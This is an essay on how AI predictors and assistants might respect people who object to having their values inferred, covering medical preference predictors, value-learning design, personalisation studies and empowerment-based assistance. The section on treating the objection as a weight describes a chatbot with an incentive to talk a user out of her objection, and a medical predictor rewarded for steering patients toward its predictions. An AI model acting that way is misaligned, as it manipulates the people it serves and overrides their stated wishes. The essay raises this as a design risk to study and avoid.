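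This meets the third step of the objection head on, but I doubt the line will hold for committed refusers.

Jardas and colleagues themselves say that the stranger's success would become part of Parfit's life if Parfit had worked for it. Some people have worked hard to avoid being predicted, by turning off memory, objecting to profiling or going to court. By that test, their wish not to be predicted is part of their lives in a way that Tilquin's embarrassment about her birthplace perhaps isn't.

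Jardas and colleagues also imagine a game show in which a couple win a million dollars if one of them correctly guesses all of the other's treatment choices. Nearly everyone would want their spouse to use whatever method worked. But contestants on such a show have agreed to let someone predict them, so the example is weak evidence about people who haven't.

Earp and colleagues give a more practical reply. Ideally, people would give permission before they lost capacity and say which of their data the predictor could use, and doctors would respect an objection to using, say, social media posts. If a patient was known to want the predictor, doctors would presume in favour of using it. Otherwise, the family would have a say. This covers patients who have stated a second-order preference. For those who haven't, a relative has to guess whether the patient would have minded, or decide without guessing.

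Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, proposes replacing the personalised predictor with a search tool. If a patient has written about what she would want, doctors can read it. If she hasn't, the model relies on patterns in other people's writing, though its answer sounds specific to her. In one of Marchegiani's examples, a woman has belonged to a church for most of her life, and it considers withdrawing life support a sin. She has recently told a friend about her doubts, but she still repeats the church's view to her family. A model trained on all her messages would probably give the church's view because it appears more often. The search tool would show her messages on both sides, word for word, with their dates and sources.

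A prediction can sometimes be both necessary and helpful, because a model can combine remarks that settle nothing individually, as Day's did when it inferred a history graduate's view of national security from his games and career plans. Still, the search tool would suit someone who minds a machine drawing conclusions, because it mostly shows observations, though it does make some inferences. In an email introducing herself to a colleague, the patient in Marchegiani's sample results wrote "My faith is a big part of who I am". The tool lists this as a sign that she may have wanted treatment to continue, a connection she never made herself. The tool could also reveal an affair or a patient's sexual orientation to the family, and Marchegiani admits that quoting people's messages exposes more than a prediction would. Someone who objects mainly to exposure would be better off with the predictor.

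### Predicting who objects to prediction

Suppose a hospital accepts the objection and wants to avoid using the predictor on patients who would mind, but most of them have not said so. The obvious solution is to predict who would mind, and Mainz points out that the predictor may well be the best tool for this. But some patients might object to that use too, so the hospital would also have to predict who they are, and so on without end.

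Mainz suspects that people care less about the higher levels, in which case the regress gradually stops mattering. But for someone who wants nobody to estimate his preferences, the first step is already a problem, because he would object for the same reason to an estimate of whether he wants his preferences estimated.

In any case, the population version probably couldn't identify the patients who object. Wendler and colleagues tested 13 characteristics, including age, race, education and income, and none significantly predicted how people answered the question in the table. Without better predictors, the software would give each patient about a 15% chance of objecting and so predict that nobody objects.

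A personalised model might do better, since people sometimes write about how they feel about being profiled. Among 1,000 patients, 150 would be objectors. If the model correctly classified 70% of the objectors and 70% of everyone else, it would identify 105 objectors and miss 45. It would also wrongly identify 255 of the other 850 patients as objectors, so fewer than a third of the patients it picked out would really object.

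The hospital could avoid these problems by not predicting anyone's preferences and doing what doctors judged to be in each patient's best interests. But then it would altogether ignore what patients want, which the predictor was invented to take into account. Mainz calls this "something in the vicinity of a dilemma", and recommends going ahead with the predictor while looking for better ways to take second-order preferences seriously.

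The second half of the dilemma applies more to patients in general than to known refusers. If Adam has said that nobody should guess what he wants, doctors who treat him according to his best interests are following the only preference he expressed. He may still get a treatment he would have hated, and people lose more in this way when good help depends more on knowing their values. But a person may knowingly take that risk, much as some people refuse a blood transfusion.

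When patients have not said whether they want their preferences predicted, any uniform policy will go against what some of them would want. Most would welcome a prediction, but a minority would object. For these patients, the survey results are a reasonable argument for using the predictor, provided the family can decline it.

### The objection as a weight

The same problem arises outside hospitals, with machines that learn people's values. Steiner, in *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, imagines a system that learns people's preferences and also respects their meta-preferences, which include how they would like to grow and what they want the system to model. The standard example is a smoker who wants a cigarette and also wants not to want it. A refuser's preference is a little different, because it concerns what someone else does to find out what she wants. The designer has to decide how the system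 should respond to either kind of preference.

One answer is to count the objection as another preference. This fits what *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the preferentist approach, which treats preferences as basic and represents them as a utility or reward function. The original assistance game did not include such an objection, but a designer could add it by reducing the reward whenever the machine estimates the values of a person who minds.

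Suppose a chatbot could plan Ruth a holiday worth 10 points more to her if it first estimated her values, but she would lose 30 points if she minded being estimated. She hasn't said whether she minds, so the chatbot uses the survey's 15% as the chance that she does. The expected loss is 0.15 × 30, or 4.5 points, which is less than the 10-point gain, so the chatbot estimates her values. It would do the same with anyone whose chance of objecting was below a third, so it would overrule everyone who objected but hadn't said so.

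Speaking up helps Ruth only up to a point. Once she tells the chatbot that she minds, it counts the full 30 points against inferring her values and stops. But if she later asks about something that matters more, such as a job or an illness, and the estimate would be worth 40 points, it starts again. The figure of 30 is also an estimate of what matters to her, so if the chatbot works out how much she minds from how she reacts, it is making the kind of inference she objects to.

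A machine that weighs the objection also has an incentive to change it. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) shows that agents that learn their values as they go can have an incentive to manipulate the process that sets those values. If Ruth's objection lowers the chatbot's score by 30 points, talking her out of it raises the score as much as planning three good holidays. The chatbot could do this gently, by mentioning now and then how much better its answers would be if it knew her properly.

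Sharadin, in *Predicting and Preferring*, raises a similar worry about medicine. Training a model only for accuracy rewards it equally for improving its predictions and for changing the world to match them, and people tend to like what they are told they like. Sharadin imagines a doctor whose software has predicted that a patient will choose radiation. When the patient asks for surgery instead, the doctor shows them gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps, because choosing surgery would lower the software's accuracy. Nobody can shape the wishes of a patient who is already unconscious, but the problem could arise if a predictor showed its guesses to people while they were still well, and it arises every day in recommendation feeds.

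Armstrong's remedy is an agent that is indifferent to changes in its own values. It pursues one goal until the change and another afterwards, and gains nothing by encouraging or preventing the change. A chatbot built this way would have no reason to manipulate Ruth into changing her mind. It could still estimate her values, though, and indifference doesn't settle what it may infer.

### The objection as a limit

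The designer could instead treat Ruth's objection as a limit, so that once she refuses, the machine doesn't estimate her values, however useful that would be. The chatbot then never compares 30 points with 40, and nobody has to measure how much she minds. People who refuse to have their values estimated can still be helped. Doctors can still restart their hearts, and a chatbot can still list hotels in Lisbon.

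Somebody must decide, however, what a refusal covers. If a patient has written "don't predict what I want", most people would still let a nurse conclude from his grimace that he wants more morphine. They would say he can't have meant to rule that out, which is itself a guess about what he wants. A machine that guesses what a refusal covers is already making the kind of inference the person refused. If it instead interprets every refusal as broadly as possible, it may become useless to people who only wanted to keep their politics to themselves.

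People also change their minds, and a machine that isn't allowed to estimate what Ruth wants can't detect when she changes hers. *Models of preferences in distant situations*, an essay by Armstrong, discusses a general form of this problem. An AI could try to work out what a person would prefer in an unfamiliar situation, but the answer is many steps removed from the person, and the AI can influence it by how it brings the situation about. Or the AI could apply the person's present preferences and meta-preferences to the new situation, but these may be wrong there. The person may then rail against the preferences of a past self that still constrain them. A refusal that Adam wrote at 30 could constrain him in this way at 80.

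Armstrong describes a person who rebels against whatever preferences the AI determines they have, a problem that resembles Gödel's work in logic on statements that refer to themselves. Refusers are a pure case. If the AI adds "dislikes being modelled" to its model of Ruth, the model becomes more accurate, but she has one more thing to object to. No improvement to the estimate can satisfy her, which is a good reason not to let the part of the system that makes the estimate decide how to handle her objection.

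### Saying so in advance

An explicit statement avoids this problem because it is more than evidence of what someone wants. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A person who says "I resign" resigns by saying it. Likewise, a patient who signs a statement refusing the predictor has refused it, and the hospital doesn't need to calculate how likely she is to mean it.

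That stops the regress at the first step. The hospital has observed whether she objects to prediction, so it need not predict this or ask whether she would object to that second prediction. The observation also settles whether her objection is a factor to weigh or a limit, if she says which. For example, she might write that nobody should estimate her wishes unless her life depends on it.

The machine still needs a rule requiring it to obey such statements, and it can't learn that rule from Ruth without estimating what she wants. A comment on Armstrong's *A theory of human values* makes the general point that control must at some stage pass to a framework or procedure that someone specified in advance. Designers of value-learning systems therefore have to choose a starting rule anyway, and "Do not infer the values of people who have told you not to" is simpler than most.

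Hospitals' experience with advance directives is discouraging. In the Washington survey, 71% of patients had never completed one. Funer and Hempeler note that those who do often write something too vague to apply, and Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead influences end-of-life decisions. A refusal of prediction should be easier to get right because the writer doesn't have to foresee a particular illness, but does have to say what should happen instead. Adam could have written, "Keep my mother out of it, don't let a computer guess, and if you're in doubt, let my sister decide." But he could then also have written that he didn't want life support.

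Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that the predictor could draft people's directives, which they would approve or correct while they are well. The directives would then record people's own decisions rather than guesses, and many more people might be persuaded to complete one. This would not help people who refuse to have their values inferred, because the software would have to infer their wishes before they could use the draft to record their objection.

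A stated preference about being predicted protects only the person who stated it. Hospitals will still need a default for patients who lost consciousness before anyone asked them, and it will be wrong for some of them. Hospitals could leave fewer patients in this position by asking on admission whether they accept having their preferences predicted, along with questions about allergies and next of kin. Companies have less excuse for guessing whether people accept this, because chatbot users can answer the question.

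## How much help depends on knowing a person's values

Chatbot users who can refuse to have their values inferred will want to know how much help they would lose by refusing. According to one argument, they would lose a great deal. Helping someone means serving that person's ends, which requires knowing what they are. People rarely state their ends in full, so an assistant has to infer the rest, and one that declines to infer will help less. Someone can accept this argument and still think that people are entitled to refuse.

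### Whether helping requires knowing

The argument is right that help serves people's ends, but nearly everyone shares many of those ends. A lifeguard can rescue a swimmer, and a chatbot can fix a spreadsheet formula, without wondering what the person cares about. And if Ruth wants nobody to estimate her values, that is also one of her ends, and an assistant fails to serve it when it estimates her values to help with her other ends.

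The claim that an assistant can't serve ends it doesn't know is weaker. Librarians help readers without learning why they want the books, and research on empowerment relies on a similar idea. One answer can also suit several purposes. If someone asks when the world war ended, an assistant can give both 1918 and 1945 without working out which war they meant. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' model of assistance, answers can be better or worse by degrees, so finding the best one isn't simply a matter of discovering what the user had in mind.

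People leave most of their goals unstated, but an assistant needs to know only those that affect the choice at hand, and it can often ask about them. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) lists three ways for a language model to learn them: the user puts them in the request, the model asks for them before answering, or it draws them out over several turns. Models have tended to ask too few questions. In *PrefDisco* (2025), they had five turns to question a user and asked an average of 1.42 questions.

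What people say about themselves can also stay useful for years. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had written a few sentences in 2023 about how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 92% agreed that the sentences still reflected their preferences.

The argument therefore has to be narrower. An assistant that declines to infer a person's values helps less when it lacks information that would change what it does and has no easy way to get it.

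### What an inference is worth

Suppose Ruth asks an assistant to book her a hotel room. The hotel has two left, a quiet one at the back and a noisier one with a view, and 70% of guests want the quiet one. The room she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0.

| What the assistant does | Chance of the right room | Cost to Ruth | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the quiet room for everyone | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
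| Infers her choice from past messages | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Asks her | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Asking wins here. *Value of Information* (2026) gives a general rule for such decisions, which is to ask only if this figure is above zero:

$$\text{net value of asking} = \text{expected value after the answer} - \text{value of acting now} - \text{cost of asking}$$

An assistant that may not infer a person's values gains 1 − 0.70 − 0.05, or 0.25, by asking a question. An assistant that may infer them gains only 0.05 from the same question, because acting now is already worth 0.90. The assistant should therefore accept a burden of up to 0.30 to ask someone who refuses inference, but only up to 0.10 to ask someone who allows it.

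These thresholds determine how much Ruth loses by refusing to have her values inferred. If the burden of a question is less than 0.10, the assistant should ask everybody, and she loses nothing by refusing. If it is 0.15, the assistant should ask her and infer for the others, and she ends up 0.05 worse off than they are. If it is more than 0.30, or if nobody can reach her (unconscious patients are the extreme case), she gets the quiet room by default and loses 0.20.

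Inference is also more useful when there are many choices, because questions become tiresome. Say a trip involves ten choices like this one, the first question lowers the trip's value by 0.05, and each later question lowers it by 0.02 more than the one before. From the fourth question on, each question reduces the value by more than the 0.10 lost by inferring the answer. For someone who accepts inference, the assistant should ask three questions and infer the other seven answers, for a total of about 9.09. For Ruth it should ask all ten, for a total of 8.6. Refusing inference reduces the value of her trip by about 5%, including the tedium of the extra questions. If the assistant neither asked nor inferred, the total would be only 7.

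Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that users can often correct an assistant after it has acted. If changing rooms lowers the value to Ruth by 0.10, booking the quiet room for everyone is worth 0.97, more than asking first. Inferring is worth 0.99, so she loses only 0.02 by refusing inference. In one of their experiments, where a language model played the user, an assistant using their method asked fewer questions once the user could correct it. Inference matters more when mistakes are hard to undo, as with surgery, but people would usually want a surgeon to ask.

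If Ruth dislikes being modelled, the assistant should subtract something from the 0.90 for inferring her values. When asking a question lowers the value by 0.15, subtracting more than 0.05 for her dislike makes asking better than inferring. When nobody can reach her, the assistant must subtract more than 0.20 before the default is better than inferring. It therefore takes a stronger objection to justify going without the information than to justify asking. If her refusal rules out inference entirely, rather than just counting against it, the assistant picks the better of asking and the default.

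### Whether using the 70% already counts as inferring

If the assistant books Ruth the quiet room because most guests want it, it treats her as though she probably wants quiet, but it needn't have inferred anything about her. It can follow a rule that gives the quiet room to every guest who hasn't said otherwise, as a restaurant puts salt on every table. One test is whether the booking would change if somebody else had made the same request. If it wouldn't, the assistant has used nothing about Ruth except her request.

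She might point out that she gets the same room either way. But she objects to conclusions about her, and a rule for all guests produces no such conclusion for anyone to store or reuse. If the assistant instead looked up her age and postcode and found that 85% of people like her want quiet, the result would depend on who she was. Austrian Post inferred people's party affinities in much this way.

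Deciding whether to ask a user what they want also requires probabilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed an assistant that asks selectively, based on its estimate of what the particular user wants. An assistant that honoured a user's refusal to have their values inferred would have to use probabilities for users in general or follow a fixed rule, such as asking whenever the options differ a lot.

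A fixed rule, such as always asking, can annoy users. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, an assistant that always asked satisfied about half of the preferences. An assistant that asked selectively did about as well with one eleventh of the questions. When it also had examples of other users' preferences, it did about six percentage points better than the one that always asked. For these simulated users, the main drawback of always asking was therefore the extra questions, though real users might stop answering and get worse help as well.

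### Understanding a request and keeping a profile

Someone who refuses to have her values inferred still needs the assistant to understand her requests. If Ruth writes "make it shorter", the assistant has to infer what "it" refers to. If she asks for a restaurant that is open at midnight, the assistant may infer that she will arrive late. An assistant that never went beyond her literal words could hardly follow an instruction. But these inferences are about what she wants done now, and the assistant can discard them when the task is over. It doesn't need to decide that she values spontaneity and remember this for next time.

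Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, show how easily software goes from what a user asks for to conclusions about the user. They had a language model list lasting facts about people from their conversations, and asked annotators to check the list. Annotators were uncertain about 1,225 of these facts. In 54% of those cases the model had generalised too far, for example by concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. In another 16% it had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, for example by listing five years in marketing on the basis of a fictional cover letter. To translate, the model needed to know which language the user wanted, but not the reason they wanted it.

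Some requests depend on a person's values. If Ruth asks which of two jobs to take, an assistant can't recommend one without some idea of how much she cares about money, security or free time. It can ask her and use the answer only in that conversation, but she will have to explain herself again the next time she asks. She could avoid that by leaving a standing note, such as "I'd rather earn less than travel for work", which the assistant keeps in her own words. When she asks about jobs, the assistant can follow the note as written, but it would be making an inference if it concluded that she would also like her holidays close to home.

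### Instructions, menus and roles

People seem to like giving instructions of this kind. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate six ways of personalising AI for usefulness, comfort and autonomy. Methods based on what people say they want, or on their ratings of answers, averaged 74.2 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological characteristics averaged 52.5. Participants rated inference higher for usefulness than for comfort or autonomy, so many apparently saw the benefit but still had reservations.

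Instructions work badly when people don't know what there is to choose from. Ruth can't ask for the room with a view if she doesn't know the hotel has one. A list of options solves this and lets her choose without explaining herself. Someone could infer a preference from the record of her choice, but the assistant doesn't have to.

A good list of options covers a wide range, and knowing about the user can narrow it. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the advice that models gave with and without a profile of the user. GPT-5.4's answers covered 87% of the options classed as useful to that user when it had no profile, and 34% when it had one. All 13 models covered less with a profile. A language model judged which options were useful, although people who checked its decisions agreed with about 84% of them. Someone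 who would rather choose for herself may be better off if the assistant knows less about her.

Menus also become useless when they are too long, so an assistant needs some basis for shortening them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, suggests one. It argues that assistants should follow the standards of a good assistant instead of trying to match each person's preferences, which change over time and can conflict. People in many jobs already do this to some extent. An accountant, for example, claims every allowance a client is entitled to without asking what the money is for.

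On this view, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants, or extend a preference from one setting to another without good reason. When someone faces a hard choice, such as between two careers, it helps them make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. That would suit Ruth, because the assistant can work out what to do from its role even when it knows nothing about her. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that a good assistant understands the values of the person it assists, and concede that it would still have to learn each user's preferences.

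Ruth could answer that she can explain her values, so nobody has to estimate them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to agree on the standards for each role. One such standard could be that an assistant doesn't estimate the values of anyone who has asked it not to. An accountant who needed to know a client's attitude to risk would normally ask, and guessing it from old receipts might well annoy the client.

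### Shops and feeds without personal data

Shopping sites can't easily ask customers what they prefer, because they have too many products. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* reports an experiment on 555,800 customers of Alibaba, the Chinese shopping platform. The researchers stopped the home page from using personal data to choose these customers' recommendations. According to CKGSB (2024), the business school where one of the researchers works, clicks on recommendations fell by 75%, page views by 34% and the value of sales by 81%. The range of recommended products shrank from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 made up 90% of the recommendations shown.

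This is far worse than the hotel example suggests. Giving every guest the more popular of two rooms satisfies 70% of them, but with millions of products, most customers don't want even the most popular one that day. Sellers lost out too, with sales falling by 90% for small and medium-sized sellers and 79% for leading ones. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), an article about the experiment, adds that purchases fell most among women, newer customers and people in smaller towns.

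However, the 81% doesn't measure lost help, because some of the missing purchases may have been things people were better off without, and customers could presumably still search for what they needed. The researchers also removed all personal data, including purchase records. A customer who refuses only inference could let the shop keep those records and put her usual groceries on the home page, or she could choose which departments to see. The experiment tested neither option, so its result is something like an upper limit on what she would lose.

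Feeds are harder to judge. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Both platforms now have to offer a similar feed in the EU. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly. They may have spent less time there because the feed had become less useful or because it had stopped wasting their time, and the trial can't distinguish between the two.

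Switching profiling off may also have different effects from never having had it. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* describes a later experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X. Turning on the algorithmic feed moved some users' opinions to the right, and the effect persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. PsyPost (2026) reports that the researchers suspected such a lasting effect might explain why the earlier trial found no change in attitudes. If so, trials that switch off long-standing users' algorithmic feeds provide little evidence about people who refuse profiling from the start.

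### When chatbots know more about their users

Chatbot users usually say what they want as they go along, so a profile adds less. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a model with memory of their earlier conversations, some used one with a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in, and the rest used one with no information about them. People noticed the personalisation but did not find the personalised models more useful or competent.

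After the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the advice. This is weak evidence that people dislike being known, because the model with a memory had no stored information about them yet. But it was instructed to personalise its answers, which may have made it sound presumptuous.

Kirk and colleagues come closest to testing the 70% rule against an individual estimate. Their participants chatted with four models without knowing which was which. One was a standard model, another was trained further on the pooled ratings of everyone in the earlier study, and a third also learned a separate adjustment for each person from that person's own ratings. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled model 4.33 points higher than the standard one, and the individual model 5.78 points higher. About three quarters of the individual model's gain therefore came without modelling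 the individual. Both gains may overstate how much the extra training helped, since it also made the models more flattering and participants rated flattery highly.

The fourth model had a written description of the user in its instructions and did worse than the standard model. Most of the gap came from its shorter answers, so it would be wrong to blame the description itself.

Other tests give clearer examples of personal information making answers worse. Wang and colleagues added user profiles before questions whose answers don't depend on the user, such as school maths problems, and accuracy fell by up to 4.3%. When they reversed the user's preference in profiles that had biased the answers, about 95% of those answers switched sides. The models were given these profiles, and having to infer them would add more mistakes.

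Models also often fail to ignore irrelevant information. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), people correctly ignored an irrelevant remembered preference 86% of the time, while models did so 6% to 38% of the time. More capable base models did worse, so the problem won't necessarily disappear as models improve.

Choosing the right information isn't enough either. Zhang and colleagues gave models only the facts about a user that human annotators had judged relevant, and annotators still rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than generic ones. The annotators were not the users, who might have rated the answers higher. In *PersonaFeedback* (2025), models that had to infer preferences from fragments of past conversation mostly did about as well as models given no information about the user.

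The hotel assistant's 90% accuracy seems too high given these results. If it were right only 65% of the time and acted on its guesses anyway, Ruth would be better off with the quiet room that everyone gets by default. A more cautious assistant would go back to that default when its evidence was weak, but models that can't ignore an irrelevant preference don't do this.

In *PrefDisco*, trying to personalise answers made them fit the user's preferences worse in 29% of cases, but generic answers still didn't meet users' needs. *The Personalization Paradox* (2025) found that personalisation helped most when the answer depended on who the user was or which rules applied to them, and less when the question only required looking up a fact. For instance, someone asking about a visa gets a much better answer if the assistant knows her nationality. She can tell it her nationality, so it doesn't need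 to infer her values.

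## Assistance that does not model the person's goals

An assistant can also help by making more things possible. A dropped kerb makes it easier for people with wheelchairs, prams and suitcases to cross the road, and the council that builds it doesn't need to know where they are going. Some researchers have tried to make machines help in this way by having them maximise a person's empowerment, or influence over what happens later. This doesn't require estimating what the person wants, so the approach might suit people who refuse to have their values inferred.

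### Influence measured in bits

Empowerment is the mutual information between what a person does now, $A$, and the state of the world later, $S'$:

$$I(A;S') = \sum_{a,s'} P(a)\,P(s' \mid a)\,\log_2\frac{P(s' \mid a)}{P(s')}$$

The fraction compares how likely a later state is after the person takes a given action with how likely it was before. If none of Ruth's actions change these probabilities, every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0, and she has no influence.

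Suppose Ruth is in a hall with open doors to two rooms and is equally likely to choose either. Each room has a probability of 1/2 before she chooses, and the one she picks has a probability of 1 afterwards. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 2, so she has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of influence. If a robot clears a blocked door that leads to two more rooms, she can reach four and has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. By this measure, the robot helps her equally whichever room she wants. Another door into one of the same four rooms would not increase her influence.

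The original definition assumes that the person chooses in whatever way would give the most influence, so it depends on what Ruth could do. *Effective* empowerment, which *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* introduced, depends on what she actually does:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is her action at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state she is in, and $s^+$ is a state a random number of steps later. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to the distant future. If Ruth goes to the kitchen nine times out of ten and to the study otherwise, her choice of door gives her only 0.47 bits, and clearing the way to two rooms she never visits adds nothing. If she always goes to the kitchen, her effective empowerment is zero, even though nobody is stopping her from going elsewhere.

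### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested the original idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. A robot could move the blocks but wasn't told which square the person was trying to reach. One version of the robot moved the blocks to increase the number of different positions the person and the blocks could end up in, which it estimated from 1,000 random sequences of moves. The other version inferred the goal from the person's moves, choosing from a list of candidate squares. The researchers ran 100 trials of each arrangement.

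| Robot's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Increases empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

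The percentages show how often the person reached the goal, and the steps are averages over the successful trials. Whenever goal inference failed, it was because the robot had put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new evidence, and both stayed stuck. This never happened with the robot that increased empowerment, but the person took almost twice as many steps from the centre as with a robot that had a short, correct list of goals.

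Du and colleagues also had 20 people try to land a simulated spacecraft between two flags, with a software copilot that could override their controls. People landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training included a bonus for empowerment, and 17% of the time when it didn't. The bonus trained the copilot to keep the craft steady, which made it easier to steer. When the bonus was too large, the copilot only kept the craft steady, hovering instead of landing.

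This study is weaker evidence than the grid experiment that an assistant can help without inferring goals. Du and colleagues rewarded both copilots for landing at the right site, which the copilots couldn't see, and let them use the pilot's last 20 inputs. They acknowledge that this kind of training implicitly encourages a copilot to work out where the pilot is heading. The study therefore shows that empowerment helped a copilot that may also have been inferring the pilot's goal.

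### Learning how much each action matters

Trying out random moves works badly when there are too many possible futures to sample. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* instead trains neural networks to predict what will happen later, once taking the person's latest action into account and once ignoring it. The robot earns a reward for the difference between the two predictions, which is larger when the action mattered more.

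On a grid with two blocks, this method learned more slowly than the one from 2020 but eventually did about as well. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than a robot that moved at random. The researchers then tested the method in Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together in awkwardly arranged kitchens, using software trained to imitate people as the "human" player.

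| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | 2020 method | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment scored highest in all three kitchens, but the methods it was compared with were weak. In Cramped Room, the robot that inferred its partner's reward did far worse than one that moved at random, so a better method of inference might well have won. In one game, the robot using effective empowerment waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. The method encourages the robot to follow its partner's lead, but filling the second pot first might have produced a soup sooner.

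### Coding assistants that stop at a decision

The first version of this idea for language models is a coding assistant. Programmers often find that an assistant starts well and then writes something they didn't want, because it guessed at a decision they should have made. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to write only the predictable part of the code.

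In one method, researchers cut a finished program at a random point and use a language model to calculate how likely the text after the cut is, given the text before it. They train the assistant to write the longest stretch after the cut whose overall probability stays above a threshold, and then stop. For example, once a programmer has begun a loop, the assistant may finish the line if the rest is obvious, but leave the programmer to decide what the loop should do.

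The link with empowerment is that the influence of the next piece of text can't be greater than its unpredictability:

$$I(\text{next text}; \text{later text}) \le H(\text{next text})$$

A programmer therefore has little influence while typing something predictable, and loses little by leaving it to the assistant. But a variable's name can be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does, so the assistant may sometimes stop for a decision that hardly matters.

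In simulations on 554 programming problems, Google's Gemma 3 27B played the programmer. It solved 17.6% of the problems with an assistant trained this way and 7.0% with the best alternative using the same assistant model. A larger model playing the programmer solved 28.2% and 17.0%, respectively.

Ellis and colleagues also had 18 people try two assistants on the same problem without knowing which was which. Fourteen preferred the one trained for empowerment. It made fewer suggestions per person (208 against 333), and people accepted a slightly larger share of them (8.1% against 6.2%) and later deleted less of what they accepted. The other assistant was the same model without extra training, with its suggestions cut off after 20 tokens (fragments of text). Some of the improvement may therefore have come from training the model to complete code.

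### When influence leads to reward

None of this explains why people with more influence should get more of what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves a connection for a machine that looks far enough ahead:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

$J$ is the reward the person can expect, averaged over everything the person might want, and $e$ is about 2.718. The person follows the same Boltzmann choice rule as the shoppers who bought lentils, and $\beta$ is larger for people who choose the better option more reliably. For a given $\beta$, more empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for $J$, but $J$ itself could still fall if it started well above that minimum. Because $J$ is an average, the theorem also gives no guarantee for any particular person.

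One of its two main assumptions is that goals are spread evenly over outcomes. In Ruth's house, before the robot has any information about her, it must treat the broom cupboard as just as likely a destination as the bedroom. According to the paper, the argument can work for other distributions, but the measure then needs a correction that favours the likelier outcomes, and someone would have to base that correction on knowledge of what people want. An even spread is itself a view of what people value, and a rather implausible one. But it is a view about people in general, which a refuser might accept more readily than one about her.

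The other assumption is that the person can eventually reach every state. The proof relies on the starting point ceasing to matter in the long run. The assumption is reasonable for moving between rooms in a house, but not for surgery, having children or other choices that people can't undo, which are the ones where they most need good help.

The proof first shows that, over a long enough horizon, empowerment can't exceed the information that a person's actions carry about their reward function. It then relates that information to the reward. The machine never has to extract the information, but under these assumptions, the more it empowers the person, the more information their actions must carry for someone else to extract.

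### Control over things nobody wants

Even a great deal of influence is useless if it is over the wrong things. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can give a person one of two sets of controls. The first is a board of seven switches, and the person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps. This gives 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. The second lets the person reach any one of four goals, at any of the three steps, or not at all. This gives only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment in the original sense would choose the switches and leave every goal out of reach.

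Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also direct this warning at work on effective empowerment. Yet by their own calculation, someone who cares only about the four goals would exercise no influence through the switchboard, so the effective version should avoid this mistake. However, it doesn't distinguish a working lift from one with its buttons swapped. If pressing 1 takes Ruth to the second floor and pressing 2 takes her to the first, her choice of button still fully determines where she goes, so she has 1 bit of influence, just as she would in a working lift. But until she learns that the buttons are swapped, she never arrives where she wants.

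The switchboard is a deliberately extreme example. In 1,000 randomly generated environments, rankings of situations by empowerment correlated moderately with rankings by how well people could attain their goals, averaging 0.58. Those environments contained no useless switches or swapped buttons, so agreement could be much lower elsewhere.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose counting goals instead. For each goal $g$ on a list of things a person might conceivably want, the machine estimates $C_g$, the chance that the person would achieve it if they tried, with a discount for delay. It then combines these into a measure of the person's power:

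$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

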